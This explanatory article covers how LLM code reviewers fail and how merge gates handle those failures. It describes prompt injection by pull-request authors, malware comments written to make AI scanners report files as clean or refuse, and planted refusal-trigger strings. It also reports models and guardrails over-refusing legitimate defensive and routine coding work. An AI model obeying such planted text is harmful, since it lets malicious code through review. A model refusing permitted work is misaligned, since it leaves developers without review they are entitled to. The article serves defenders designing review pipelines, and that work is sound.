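# How LLM code reviewers fail on unexpected or adversarial input, and what that does to a review pipeline

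## What does an LLM code reviewer do, and how can it fail to give a verdict?

Most software teams want a second person to check a change before it enters a shared codebase. The programmer opens a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes (GitLab calls it a merge request), and a colleague reads the diff, the lines that the pull request adds and removes. Many teams now have an LLM code reviewer check the change before the colleague does, or instead of the colleague. This program sends the change to a large language model, the kind of text-predicting system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and returns findings or a verdict. A merge gate, the automated rule that decides whether a pull request may be merged, can then take the result into account.

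Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, reports in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) that the median wait for a first human review was often hours. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, its in-house AI reviewer completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19.

A review can end in four ways:

- Correct verdict: the reviewer reads the change and judges it rightly.
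- False approval: the review completes and passes a change that contains a serious defect.
- Partial review: a verdict comes back, but the reviewer read only part of the change.
- No verdict: the review ends without a usable judgement, through refusal, error, timeout or unreadable output.

Reviewers also block sound changes by mistake, but then the author notices within minutes and complains.

### One pull request, step by step

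Suppose an engineer changes sixty lines in a login module. The same pull request updates the project's lock file, a long machine-written list of the exact library versions the project uses.

The reviewer first collects the diff and discards part of it. Cloudflare's filter drops lock files, third-party code copied into the project, compressed web assets, and any file whose opening lines mark it as machine-generated. Database migrations are exempt from the last rule, because migration tools often mark their output as generated even though it contains changes that need review. Copilot, GitHub's reviewer, skips dependency files, logs and SVG images. Skipping lock files is usually reasonable, since they are long and contain little of interest. But if the serious defect is a bad library version, the filter canremove the only evidence of it before the model runs, so the review is partial by design.

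Cruder truncation discards more of the diff. In a freeCodeCamp tutorial, a small reviewer built around Claude keeps only the first 4,000 characters of the diff to control cost. That is about a hundred lines at forty characters a line.

Cloudflare's system also sets the number of agents according to the size and file path of a change. Changes of ten lines or fewer normally get one general reviewer and a coordinating model, and changes of up to a hundred lines get four agents. Larger changes, and any change whose file path looks security-related, get seven or more, including a security specialist. The login module's path is enough to put it in this last group. A sixty-line change to equally sensitive code would get four agents if its path didn't look security-related, and would probably be somewhat more likely to be falsely approved.

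Next the program builds the prompt, the text the model will receive, by combining its own standing instructions with material from the pull request: the description, earlier comments, previous findings, the project's custom instructions, and the diff or a pointer to it. Most problems at this step come from length. Until GitHub (2026) removed the limit in June, Copilot read only the first 4,000 characters of a project's instruction files, so the model never received any rules after that point. Some of Cloudflare's jobs failed because a huge merge request description exceeded Linux's size limit for a command-line argument. A prompt can also exceed the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Cloudflare's program doesn't try another model in that case, because Cloudflare reasons that the other model has the same limit.

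Then the program calls the model and waits. The provider may be down or overloaded. The model may refuse on safety grounds, or a guardrail, a safety filter separate from the model, may cut off the answer. The answer may also take too long. Cloudflare gives each specialist five minutes (ten for code quality) and the whole set 25 minutes, and it kills any session that has produced no output for 60 seconds. If a model is overloaded, Cloudflare sends the request to an older model of the same family. The coordinator can still write a verdict from the remaining reports when a specialist fails. But if the security specialist is the one that times out, any file that only it would have opened goes unread.

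Similarly, Copilot posts a review without the wider project context when GitHub Actions, the service that runs its deeper analysis, is unavailable. It posts no review when the budget for reviews runs out.

The model returns its answer as text, which ordinary code has to parse. Cloudflare's specialist reviewers return findings in a fixed format and grade each one as critical, warning or suggestion. A model that hits its output limit stops mid-sentence, and Cloudflare's program detects this and retries. The freeCodeCamp reviewer doesn't retry. It caps the answer at 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and requires eight fields for each finding, so the review of a change with many problems is the most likely to be cut off and become unreadable. Parsing also checks only the answer's format, so a wrong answer in the correct format still passes.

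Finally, the reviewer reports a result. At Cloudflare, the coordinating model drops duplicates and findings that look speculative, then applies a fixed scale. One warning in an otherwise clean change still earns an approval, several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk cause the bot to withdraw its earlier approval, and a critical finding blocks the merge. Cloudflare says this process is explicitly biased toward approval. Even when every component is working, the reviewer can approve a faulty change because the specialists miss a real problem or the coordinator discards it as speculative. Cloudflare says its reviewers regularly struggle with problems such as subtle timing bugs and breakage in other systems.

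The merge gate receives almost none of this information. It checks a status, such as success, failure or neutral, or it counts approvals. Neither shows how much of the diff the model read.

### Why a failed review looks like a clean one

When a reviewer reports no problems, people tend to assume there were none. But a review that broke halfway can look the same as one that finished and found nothing.

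Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a managed service that attaches a check to each pull request. The check always completes with a neutral conclusion, which on GitHub never blocks a merge. A review that hits an internal error or times out therefore gives the same result as a clean one, a neutral conclusion with no findings. The check's title distinguishes these cases, but a developer who only skims the comments won't see it. A clean review may add a short confirming comment, but it may not, so a developer can't infer from a missing comment that the review failed.

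Teams that want to block merges on these findings can have a script read the severity counts from the check's output, as Anthropic suggests. The script also needs a rule for missing counts, because if it treats them as zero, a review that times out will count as a pass.

Even a careful reader may be unable to tell that a review is partial. The freeCodeCamp reviewer returns a verdict, a summary and a list of findings, but has no field for coverage. If the model stops after a hundred lines and has found nothing, the comment on the pull request reports no findings, whether the diff ended there or continued for another two thousand lines. Cloudflare tuned its system to produce few findings, about 1.2 per review, because developers learn to ignore a noisy reviewer. That seems like the right engineering choice to me, but it means a review with no findings doesn't look suspicious.

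### Who writes what the model reads

All of these failures can happen by accident, but a pull request's author can also cause them deliberately, because the author writes much of what the model reads, including the code, its comments and the description. With Copilot, a pull request can also change the custom instructions for its own review, because Copilot reads them from the head branch, the branch that holds the proposed changes. GitHub set it up this way so that developers can test new instructions before merging them.

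Prompt injection is text inside the material under review that the model treats as an instruction. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022 and gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV, which the recruiter's screening model follows instead of scoring the CV. Someone submitting code can attack an LLM code reviewer in the same way.

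Older systems also mixed commands with data, but later designs separated them. Telephone switches once accepted control tones on the same line as the caller's voice, so whistling could command the network. According to Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a new standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel, so whistling no longer worked. Databases have parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets a user's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent. They "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data", as David C puts it, because a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Cloudflare's prompt uses tags to separate sections, and Cloudflare strips those tags from merge request descriptions. This stops an author from faking a section boundary, but the rest of the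 author's text still reaches the model.

David C therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component whose privileges a less privileged party can exploit. A reviewer that can approve changes fits this description well, because a change's author lacks that power.

Models have become much harder to fool. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that on a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5, and that no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic had earlier written that a rate of around 1%, for Opus 4.5 in browser use, "still represents meaningful risk". None of these tests measured code review, but they suggest that prompt injection now usually fails and can still sometimes succeed, and an author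 who can push a new version and trigger a new review gets more than one try.

### Fail open and fail closed

When a check breaks, the system around it either lets the change through (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed).

The idea goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which lists eight design principles, including "fail-safe defaults", the rule that a system should refuse access unless something explicitly grants it. Their reasoning applies almost unchanged to merge gates. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing, which people notice quickly, while one that forbids things tends to fail by allowing them, which can go unnoticed for a long time. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to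 get in.

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, applied the distinction to network intrusion detectors, which watch traffic for signs of attack. A good firewall fails closed, so if it crashes, the network behind it becomes unreachable. An intrusion detector only watches copies of the traffic, so it fails open by its nature, and an attacker who can crash it can continue undetected. Ptacek and Newsham also showed that a detector and the machine it protects can process different data. All four commercial products they tested were vulnerable to every kind of attack they tried. In code review, a reviewer that returns no verdict resembles the crashed detector, and a partial review resembles the data mismatch, because the model reads a shortened copy while the project merges the original.

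A code reviewer described as "fail-closed" can still let a change be merged. In the freeCodeCamp tutorial, the program turns unreadable model output into a "fail-closed" result with the verdict "fail". It then posts that result as a comment and the job ends normally, so nothing stops the merge unless a person reads the comment and acts. An error from the model provider does make the job fail, because the call to the provider is outside the code that handles unreadable output.

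Failing closed also has drawbacks. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle*, questions whether denying access is still enough for connected cars and planes. A stalled pull request is rarely as serious as denied access in a car or plane, but it can delay an urgent fix. Cloudflare lets a human reviewer force an approval regardless of what the model found. Engineers did so 288 times in the first month, on 0.6% of merge requests.

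### Adviser, required check, sole approver

The damage from a bad or missing review depends on what else stands between the change and the project.

An adviser leaves comments for a human reviewer, who decides. Anthropic's service works this way, and so does Copilot by default. The Rust compiler project recommends the same role in the rustc-dev-guide's *Reviewing with LLMs*, and advises contributors to prefer more reliable tools, such as linters, where they exist and not to rely on the model that produced a change as its only reviewer. If an adviser returns nothing, the human still reads the code without its help, though perhaps less closely if they take the lack of comments to mean that it found no problems.

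A required check is an automated test whose result the merge gate requires, usually alongside other tests and often a human approval. A team can change an LLM reviewer from advisory to required, sometimes with one line of configuration. The check from Qodex, a small vendor, always reports a neutral result until a team turns on blocking. After that, it reports a failure if Qodex has verified a sufficiently severe finding, and a success otherwise. The remaining checks may still catch a defect that the reviewer misses, while a missing verdict either holds up the merge or removes one layer of protection, depending on the gate.

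A sole approver is the only reviewer who must approve a change before it can merge. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a feature, introduced in September, that lets administrators count Copilot's approval toward the number a repository requires. Where that number is one, no human has to look at the pull request. The feature is a public preview, off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain file paths. Cloudflare's bot also approves and blocks merge requests, although Cloudflare writes that the system doesn't replace human review.

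If Copilot is the sole approver and returns nothing, the change waits, which is the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. A reviewer that can only object has the opposite default, so the change can merge if the reviewer returns nothing. Having a sole approver gives no protection against a false approval, or a partial review that ends in approval, because the change can then merge without a person reading the code.

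## Why do models refuse to review legitimate code?

A reviewer may fail to return a verdict even when every part of the pipeline works, because the model or its provider declines to answer. Willison (2026) quotes an example from Kate Moussouris, a security specialist. In June 2026, researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added new code with planted vulnerabilities, and asked three Claude models for a security review. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code, and turned the answers into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris argues that these were ordinary defensive requests.

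### Trained reluctance and guardrails

Two separate mechanisms can produce a refusal. The first is the model's own training to decline dangerous requests. The model writes these refusals itself, usually in a polite sentence or two. Because it learns to refuse from examples, it may also decline a harmless request that resembles a harmful one.

The second cause of refusals is a guardrail, which runs outside the model. Anthropic's guardrails include classifiers, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that check both the request and the answer. When a classifier fires, it blocks the answer, whatever the model would have written.

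A team that gets a guardrail relaxed may still receive refusals from the model itself. In a comparison published in August 2026, OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a tool that gets around a Mac's password store. The model declined under the standard guardrails and again, in nearly the same words, under an access level for approved defenders. A specialist security model did answer.

Guardrails also block some harmless requests by design. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block even requests that it believes are probably benign, and calls this a safety margin. Requests must look very clearly safe to get through, which makes it harder to disguise an attack. Fable 5 launched with a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model. The test that Moussouris describes came from Amazon researchers, and the US government put export controls on the model after learning of their report. Anthropic suspended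 Fable 5 for everyone on 12 June and restored it on 1 July with an improved classifier. The new classifier blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

A code reviewer is especially exposed to this because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns users that content they didn't type can trigger a classifier. A diff can therefore trigger one even when the reviewer's instructions are harmless. For example, a test for a security fix often reproduces the attack that the fix prevents, so some of the changes that most need careful review are also the most likely to look dangerous.

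### What the calling program receives

A refusal can reach the calling program in several forms, and a program that wasn't written to handle refusals won't detect most of them.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists a refusal by the model itself as a standard text response, so the program receives a sentence declining the task where it expected findings. A strict parser will reject this as unreadable, but one that only searches for the word "critical" will find nothing and may count the review as clean.

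When a classifier stops a response, the API sets the "stop reason", a field that records why the answer ended, to "refusal". The response still carries HTTP status 200, the code for success. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives an example in which the model has produced no output and the content is an empty list. A classifier can also fire after the model has started writing, which leaves the program with a partial answer that Anthropic tells developers to discard. A reviewer that keeps it may post an incomplete review, with the first two findings but not the third.

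Monitoring that only counts errors will miss refusals. In a batch, where a program submits many requests together and collects the answers later, the API even marks a refused request as "succeeded".

OpenAI's safeguards more often produce an error or no answer. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, cyber_policy. Customers whose contracts bar OpenAI from retaining their data can get this error for a single suspicious request, sometimes in the middle of an answer. Other customers get it when OpenAI has limited their access. OpenAI may also hold back an answer while it runs further checks. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that if the answer fails them, the request stops and no text arrives.

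| What happened | What the program receives | What careless code may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines in its own words | Ordinary text | Unreadable output, or no findings |
| A Claude classifier fires before the answer | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", empty content | No findings |
| A Claude classifier fires during the answer | The same stop reason after partial text | A short but complete review |
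| Anthropic's input or copyright checks fail | A 400 error | A badly formed request |
| OpenAI flags a request or limits access | The error cyber_policy, possibly mid-answer | An outage |
| OpenAI's delayed check fails | No text | A slow model |

A program that checks for refusals can still miss some. The *Handle streaming refusals* page distinguishes the model's own refusals from those with the stop reason "refusal", but in a code example that Anthropic published in June 2026, both arrive with that stop reason. A reviewer has to handle either case. Libraries between the program and the provider can also change the stop reason's name. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports the same refusal as "content_filter", according to its documentation, so a check for "refusal" would miss it.

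A reviewer's output format can also cause refusals. Anthropic blocks requests that ask a model to write out its internal reasoning, to stop competitors from copying how its models reason. It lists a reasoning field in a structured answer as a common cause of these refusals. A developer who adds such a field to each finding, hoping for better explanations, could get refusals on ordinary pull requests. Asking for a short explanation or the evidence behind a finding is fine.

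### Why a refusal can persist

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the program resends the earlier messages to continue a conversation. The guardrail then rechecks any text that triggered it before. Anthropic tells developers to remove or reword the message that triggered the refusal, or to clear the history, because otherwise the refusals continue. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rejected even simple follow-up requests in April 2026 because of material from earlier in a session, and users had to start again.

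Starting a new session helps less in code review, because the text that triggers the refusal is often in the diff itself, and the model will probably refuse the same diff again. Anthropic warns that sending a refused request to the same model again usually produces another refusal. Removing the text from the code may not be enough either, because the prompt can also include earlier comments that quote it. A reviewer that can open other files may also read flagged text from outside the change, which then stays in the context for the rest of the review.

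OpenAI may suspend a customer's access to the model if the customer's traffic repeatedly looks suspicious, and its appeals page refers to a seven-day period. The suspension can be limited to one user if the customer labels each request with a user identifier. Otherwise it can cover the whole organisation. A review bot often makes all its calls from one account, so pull requests from a team that works on exploit detection might stop the bot from reviewing anyone's code.

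A customer of Microsoft's Azure, which resells OpenAI's models, had a similar problem. Alvarez (2025), in *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, reported an error that blocked the customer's entire resource. Alvarez suspected that study material uploaded by medical students had caused the block, and had expected the service to deny only the offending request.

### How often do models refuse defenders?

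No provider publishes a refusal rate for code review. The closest measurement is in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). *Defensive Refusal Bias* analyses 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. It treats every refusal as a mistake because the organisers had authorised the work.

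The models refused 291 of the requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, 6.6%. By task, the models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack, 34.3% of those to analyse malware, 22.7% of those to assess vulnerabilities, 18.9% of those to respond to an incident and none of those for help with reading logs.

Models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained at least one of eleven words common in descriptions of attacks, and 11.2% of the rest. But these words explain only a small part of the refusals. The published percentages imply that models refused about 36 of the roughly 118 requests that contained any of the words, and about 255 requests that contained none.

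Work by Campbell and colleagues also suggests that models respond to how much a request resembles harmful material overall. They trained simple classifiers to predict which requests a model would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only the presence of attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, scored 0.827. If models respond to code the same way, renaming a few variables won't reliably prevent a refusal.

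Models refused 21.8% of the requests in which students said they were authorised or on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. Among requests with attack vocabulary, they refused 50.0% of those that also claimed authorisation and 28.7% of those that didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may mark a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make false ones.

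This finding rests on few cases. The 50.0% is about five refusals in ten requests. Campbell and colleagues also rewrote refused requests to remove the claim of authorisation, and the rate for the group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a change of about ten requests. They don't report resending the original wording, and since a model's answers vary, some of those requests might have succeeded anyway. Teams often tell a reviewer in its standing instructions that it is an authorised security tool. The study is a good reason to test that wording, but its evidence is too limited to show that removing it will help.

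The overall rates are probably too high as well. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the answers for set phrases, and also counted vague, unhelpful answers as refusals. In a check of 200 answers, this method labelled 50% as refusals, while human readers labelled 35%. One of the phrases is a warning that something is potentially malicious, which a helpful answer about malware might well contain, so the overcount may be worst in the tasks with the highest rates. The study also treats every request as legitimate, which is generous to the students. A cautious human expert might also have hesitated over one published request, which was for a program that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, for practice.

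More importantly, students typed these requests for help during a simulated attack, none of them asked for a pull request review, and the models date from 2024. An instruction to look for bugs sounds more innocent than most of these requests, but a diff, unlike a one-line question, can contain working attack code. It's hard to say which effect is larger, so these percentages shouldn't be used to estimate how often a code reviewer would refuse. Refusals are still a concern for code review, because a student who is refused can rephrase the question or do the job by hand, while an automated system, as Campbell and colleagues point out, can fail silently and still report the task as complete.

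### Ordinary work that guardrails blocked

User reports from 2026 show how far accidental blocking can extend. They can't be used to estimate how common it is, because the people who complain on a forum are mostly those whose work was interrupted.

In April, people who develop exploits and analyse vulnerabilities complained that Claude Code was blocking their work, though their sessions had worked days before. In June, Franceschi-Bicchierai's TechCrunch report *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* quoted a researcher who complained that even asking for a code review set off the guardrail.

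Other cases had no obvious connection to security. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported that Anthropic's usage policy blocked requests to switch a setting from true to false and to change what a test expects. Cursor said in reply to another complaint, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, that it was seeing "a lot of false positives on legit code" and that the errors came directly from Anthropic.

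Models seem to refuse low-level programming work more often than most other kinds. yurukusa (2026), an independent developer, collected reports of Claude Code blocking people who were installing firmware, running audit commands or hardening software. it-daily found that Fable 5 had particular trouble with C, C++ and Rust, and that it sometimes switched to an older model before it would look for unused lines of code. Some common programming terms were enough to cause a block, including a reserved keyword in Rust that a reviewer can hardly avoid.

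OpenAI's tools have had the same problem. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a 9 July update to the Codex command-line agent caused its safety check to classify ordinary uploads to private code repositories as data theft.

Standard legal text can be blocked for a different reason. In *Tell HN*, freedomben described three projects in May 2026 where a content filter stopped Claude from adding the AGPLv3, a widely used open-source licence. In 2025, mccoyb had reported the same problem with a related licence in *Claude Code fails to fetch or create the GPL v3.0 license*, where the block appeared as a 400 error. Anthropic explains in *Why am I receiving an 'Output blocked by content filtering policy' error?* that the filter exists to stop Claude from reproducing existing text and implies no judgement about the content. Claude could write the file when mccoyb pasted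 the licence into the prompt, so reading a licence didn't cause a block in that case. A reviewer that only comments on a licence file should therefore rarely be blocked, but one that suggests a missing licence and writes it out may be.

Anthropic has blocked requests most broadly in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology queries blocked. In August, a new classifier cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier, so a pull request to drug-design software could plausibly trigger it too.

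### How the newest models handle a flagged review

Anthropic's current models often pass a flagged request to an older model instead of refusing it. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Which requests they pass on depends on the model.

Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, the tier below Fable, accept requests to scan source code for vulnerabilities and to sort security issues by urgency. They fall back to Opus 4.8 for writing exploits, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and finding vulnerabilities in compiled programs. An ordinary code review is permitted, but reviewing a diff that contains exploit code may not be.

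The Fable models are stricter. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* covers versions up to Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, and tells users to expect high fallback rates even on routine security tasks. Flagged security requests fall back to Opus 4.8. Biology requests and a narrow set of tasks in building large AI models go to Opus 5.

Anthropic's more detailed account for Fable 5 shows how awkwardly code review fits these rules. Anthropic doesn't intend to block debugging, secure coding or fixes for known vulnerabilities. It expects to allow many requests to find vulnerabilities that other models or tools could also find, but still blocks a large fraction of them as part of the safety margin. It aims to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. A thorough security review involves all of this work. A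 team might pay for the stronger model to find subtle flaws, but those are the flaws the model is least likely to help with. Verified defenders can apply for looser limits, although Anthropic says that reviewing code doesn't require this.

Anthropic wrote at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers every kind of use, and a reviewer that reads security code all day would presumably trigger them more often. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's.

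Anthropic's own apps automatically switch a flagged request to an older model. A company that builds a reviewer on the API has to turn this fallback on, or flagged requests return the refusal. The fallback doesn't apply to batches or to Haiku 5.5, the cheapest current model, and it doesn't carry over to further model calls that a tool makes during a request. If a reviewer starts its specialists through such calls, the coordinating model could have a fallback while the security specialist, which is the most likely to need one, has none. If the older model is overloaded, the program gets the original refusal.

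OpenAI has also used fallbacks. Its spring 2026 *Cyber Safety* page for Codex users says that work automated systems wrongly flag as suspicious may go to the older GPT-5.2.

A fallback is usually better than no review, but a weaker model then reviews the most security-sensitive changes. Anthropic's API names the model that answered, so a reviewer can record when this happens. Fable 5, however, launched in June 2026 with limits on its help with building large AI models, and these were hidden from users for a few days. Anthropic's explanation, quoted by Willison, was that hidden safeguards could be narrower and so cause few false positives. It made the limits visible after complaints, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff".

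## Can an attacker make a reviewer refuse on purpose?

An attacker can deliberately make some models refuse, depending on how the models are accessed. During 2026, several malware authors added text to their files that seems meant to trigger a model's guardrail, and in June the security company JFrog found that such text stopped some models from analysing a real malware sample. Nearly all the evidence comes from malware scanning, where a model judges whether a suspicious file is dangerous. There are few measurements of planted refusals in pull request review, but the two tasks are similar because in both the model reads text that an attacker may have written.

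### No verdict instead of a clean one

The first malware authors who wrote for AI scanners wanted the scanners to classify their code as harmless. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a survey for Cisco's threat research group Talos, traces the practice to FRUITSHELL, a script from January 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. In a comment at the top, its author tells AI systems that the script only generates prime numbers, though it contains no code for generating them. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes another attempt from 2025 that tried to do the same to a model and failed.

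Later attackers tried to make the reviewer refuse. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) says the sample JFrog tested was meant to prevent the scanner from giving any verdict, rather than to get a clean one.

An attacker can probably get a refusal more easily than a clean verdict, which requires misleading the model about code that it may be examining closely. A refusal doesn't require the model to accept any claim or follow any instruction in the file. The text only has to trigger the guardrail, and providers deliberately set guardrails to block some harmless requests too.

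The attacker also gains less from a refusal than from a false approval. A false approval will get a bad change through most merge gates, but a refusal helps only if the gate fails open or the person who takes over the review reads carelessly. A team that logs refusals can also see which change caused one.

### Anthropic's refusal test string

For a time, the most dependable trigger was a fixed string of characters that made Anthropic's API return a refusal. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, explains that Anthropic itself documented this string. Developers could use it to check that their programs cope with refusals, without having to write a request that really broke the rules.

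The string worked anywhere in the prompt, including in text the developer hadn't written. Anyone who could get it into a document, log or support ticket could therefore stop a Claude-based program that later read it. Frichette lists code review among the workflows an attacker could halt this way, and adds that a user might do it to escape an automated compliance check. The refusals continued for as long as the string stayed in the conversation history. Because the string was specific to Anthropic, an attacker could also tell from a refusal that the program used an Anthropic model.

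Frichette credits Austin Parker with the original research and points to a malware sample that used the technique. A second documented string, meant for a different test, was much less reliable.

Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer triggers the refusal. Frichette describes it as a risk that developers create when they put untrusted text into a prompt without safeguards, and never considered it a vulnerability in Claude. That is mostly fair, since a program that handled refusals properly would have lost one answer and continued running. But careful teams were exposed too, because a team that used the string to test its refusal handling, as Anthropic intended, would probably have stored it in its own repository, where a Claude-based reviewer could read it.

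The patch disabled a known string. Anthropic can't fix the general problem the same way, because a guardrail has to react to text that looks dangerous, and an attacker can write text like that.

### The Hades packages

On 8 June 2026, attackers used stolen access tokens to publish malicious versions of six Python packages on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (Raj, 2026) reports that they uploaded all six in under a minute. The packages serve researchers in genomics and related fields. Each malicious version carried Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals passwords and access keys from developers' machines and uses them to publish infected versions of other packages. The name Hades comes from a phrase the attackers attached to the repositories where they stored stolen data.

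In the loader, the file that starts the worm, lines 1 to 99 are a comment containing fake secret instructions to a language model and requests for help with biological and nuclear weapons. The payload, the code that does the damage, is on line 101. Comments don't run, so the text has no effect on the victim's machine. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes an analysis that concludes the comment was meant for AI-assisted tools.

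Analysts differ slightly on what the text was supposed to do to those tools. Raj describes it as padding that fills the opening lines some tools use to classify a file. *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes the security company Socket, which lists refusal as one of several possible effects in weak pipelines, along with confusing the model or making it classify the file too early. StepSecurity, another security company, found a prompt in the same campaign that instructed models to report the package as clean. The attackers may not have known which approach would work, and adding both took almost no effort.

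The campaign went well beyond six packages. On 21 June, WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) reported 23 more malicious package versions, in addition to 37 infected installation files researchers had already found. Researchers had linked earlier waves to a criminal group called TeamPCP, but the worm's source code leaked in May, and The Hacker News considers the attribution of anything after 12 May uncertain. Australian police arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP in August. Because of the leak, other criminals can copy the worm's methods, including its decoys, without understanding them.

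There is little sign that the comment protected the malware. Endor Labs, Raj's company, had all six packages quarantined within 30 minutes of publication. The attackers had uploaded Python packages with a JavaScript tool, an obvious warning sign that can be detected without a language model. These accounts contain no named example of a scanner refusing to read the file.

An LLM code reviewer working for one of the six projects would not have seen the comment, because the attackers published directly to PyPI. Raj found no matching changes in the projects' GitHub repositories. A project that used one of these packages might have received a pull request to raise the version number, but the diff would have shown only the new number, not the package's contents. That project's reviewer would have seen the comment only if it opened the installed files, or if the team kept copies of its dependencies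 in its own repository.

But the worm does write to other people's repositories, adding settings files that run the worm when a developer opens the project in certain editors or AI coding tools. If a project requires pull requests for every change, a reviewer could read those files, though Raj doesn't report any decoy text in them.

### GuardBreaker

At the end of August 2026, the Slovak security company ESET disclosed a similar decoy in a targeted attack and named the technique GuardBreaker. ESET's *GuardBreaker*, a longer account from 10 September, describes a script that attackers used early in an operation against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script contains a fake request for help building a nuclear weapon.

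ESET ties the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group that usually attacks transport and energy organisations. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses and that fetches further malware. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group has previously broken into organisations and handed suitable targets to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence.

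ESET takes the comment as a sign that UAC-0099 expected the target's defences to include an AI system. In other recent attacks, the group's malware checked for well-known analysis programs running on the machine, so the group does consider who might be examining its code. But adding a comment takes so little effort that the group could have done it without knowing anything about this target, and news of the Hades decoy had been public for more than two months.

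No public report names a model or security product that GuardBreaker has bypassed. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) noted this on 7 September, and ESET's own article three days later describes the attackers' aim but doesn't identify a tool that failed. The decoy is much shorter than the one in Hades, so a model's response to one wouldn't reliably predict its response to the other.

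### A fingerprinting script that models wouldn't decode

*Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?* (veritas, 2026) describes a crawl of 10,000 sites in search of fingerprinting scripts, which recognise a visitor's browser by tiny differences in how it draws graphics. Developers often obfuscate these scripts, scrambling the code so that it still runs but is hard to read. In one script running on ordinary websites, some function names referred to poisons and overdoses. The script also contained a long run of invisible characters, which veritas decoded into a fake instruction to ignore safety rules and explain how to do various dangerous things.

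The likely purpose was to stop people from using a language model to unscramble the script. veritas asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to do it, explaining that the names seemed deliberately misleading. Astra refused, citing the risks of biological research, and refused again with an option called Daybreak Blue switched on. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, unscrambled the script when given the same prompt, even though part of the hidden text was apparently aimed at Chinese models.

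This was one person's informal test, with no count of repeated attempts, and it doesn't show whether the model or a guardrail produced the refusals, but it is the most direct evidence about a GPT-6 model. The user had correctly worked out what the decoy was for and told the model so, but still got a refusal. This is consistent with Campbell and colleagues' finding that students who said they were authorised got no fewer refusals. A team that hopes to solve the problem by warning its reviewer about decoys should test whether the warning changes anything.

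The script also includes commands that resemble malware and run only on a server with a particular setting switched on. veritas treats them as apparently malicious, but the lines that open sensitive files discard whatever they read, so this part may be another decoy.

This case is closer to everyday code review than Hades or GuardBreaker. Companies often put third-party scripts on their websites, and some store a copy in their own repository. A developer who stored a copy of this script could unintentionally make the LLM reviewer refuse, and a colleague viewing the diff wouldn't see the hidden text.

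### JFrog's test of one sample

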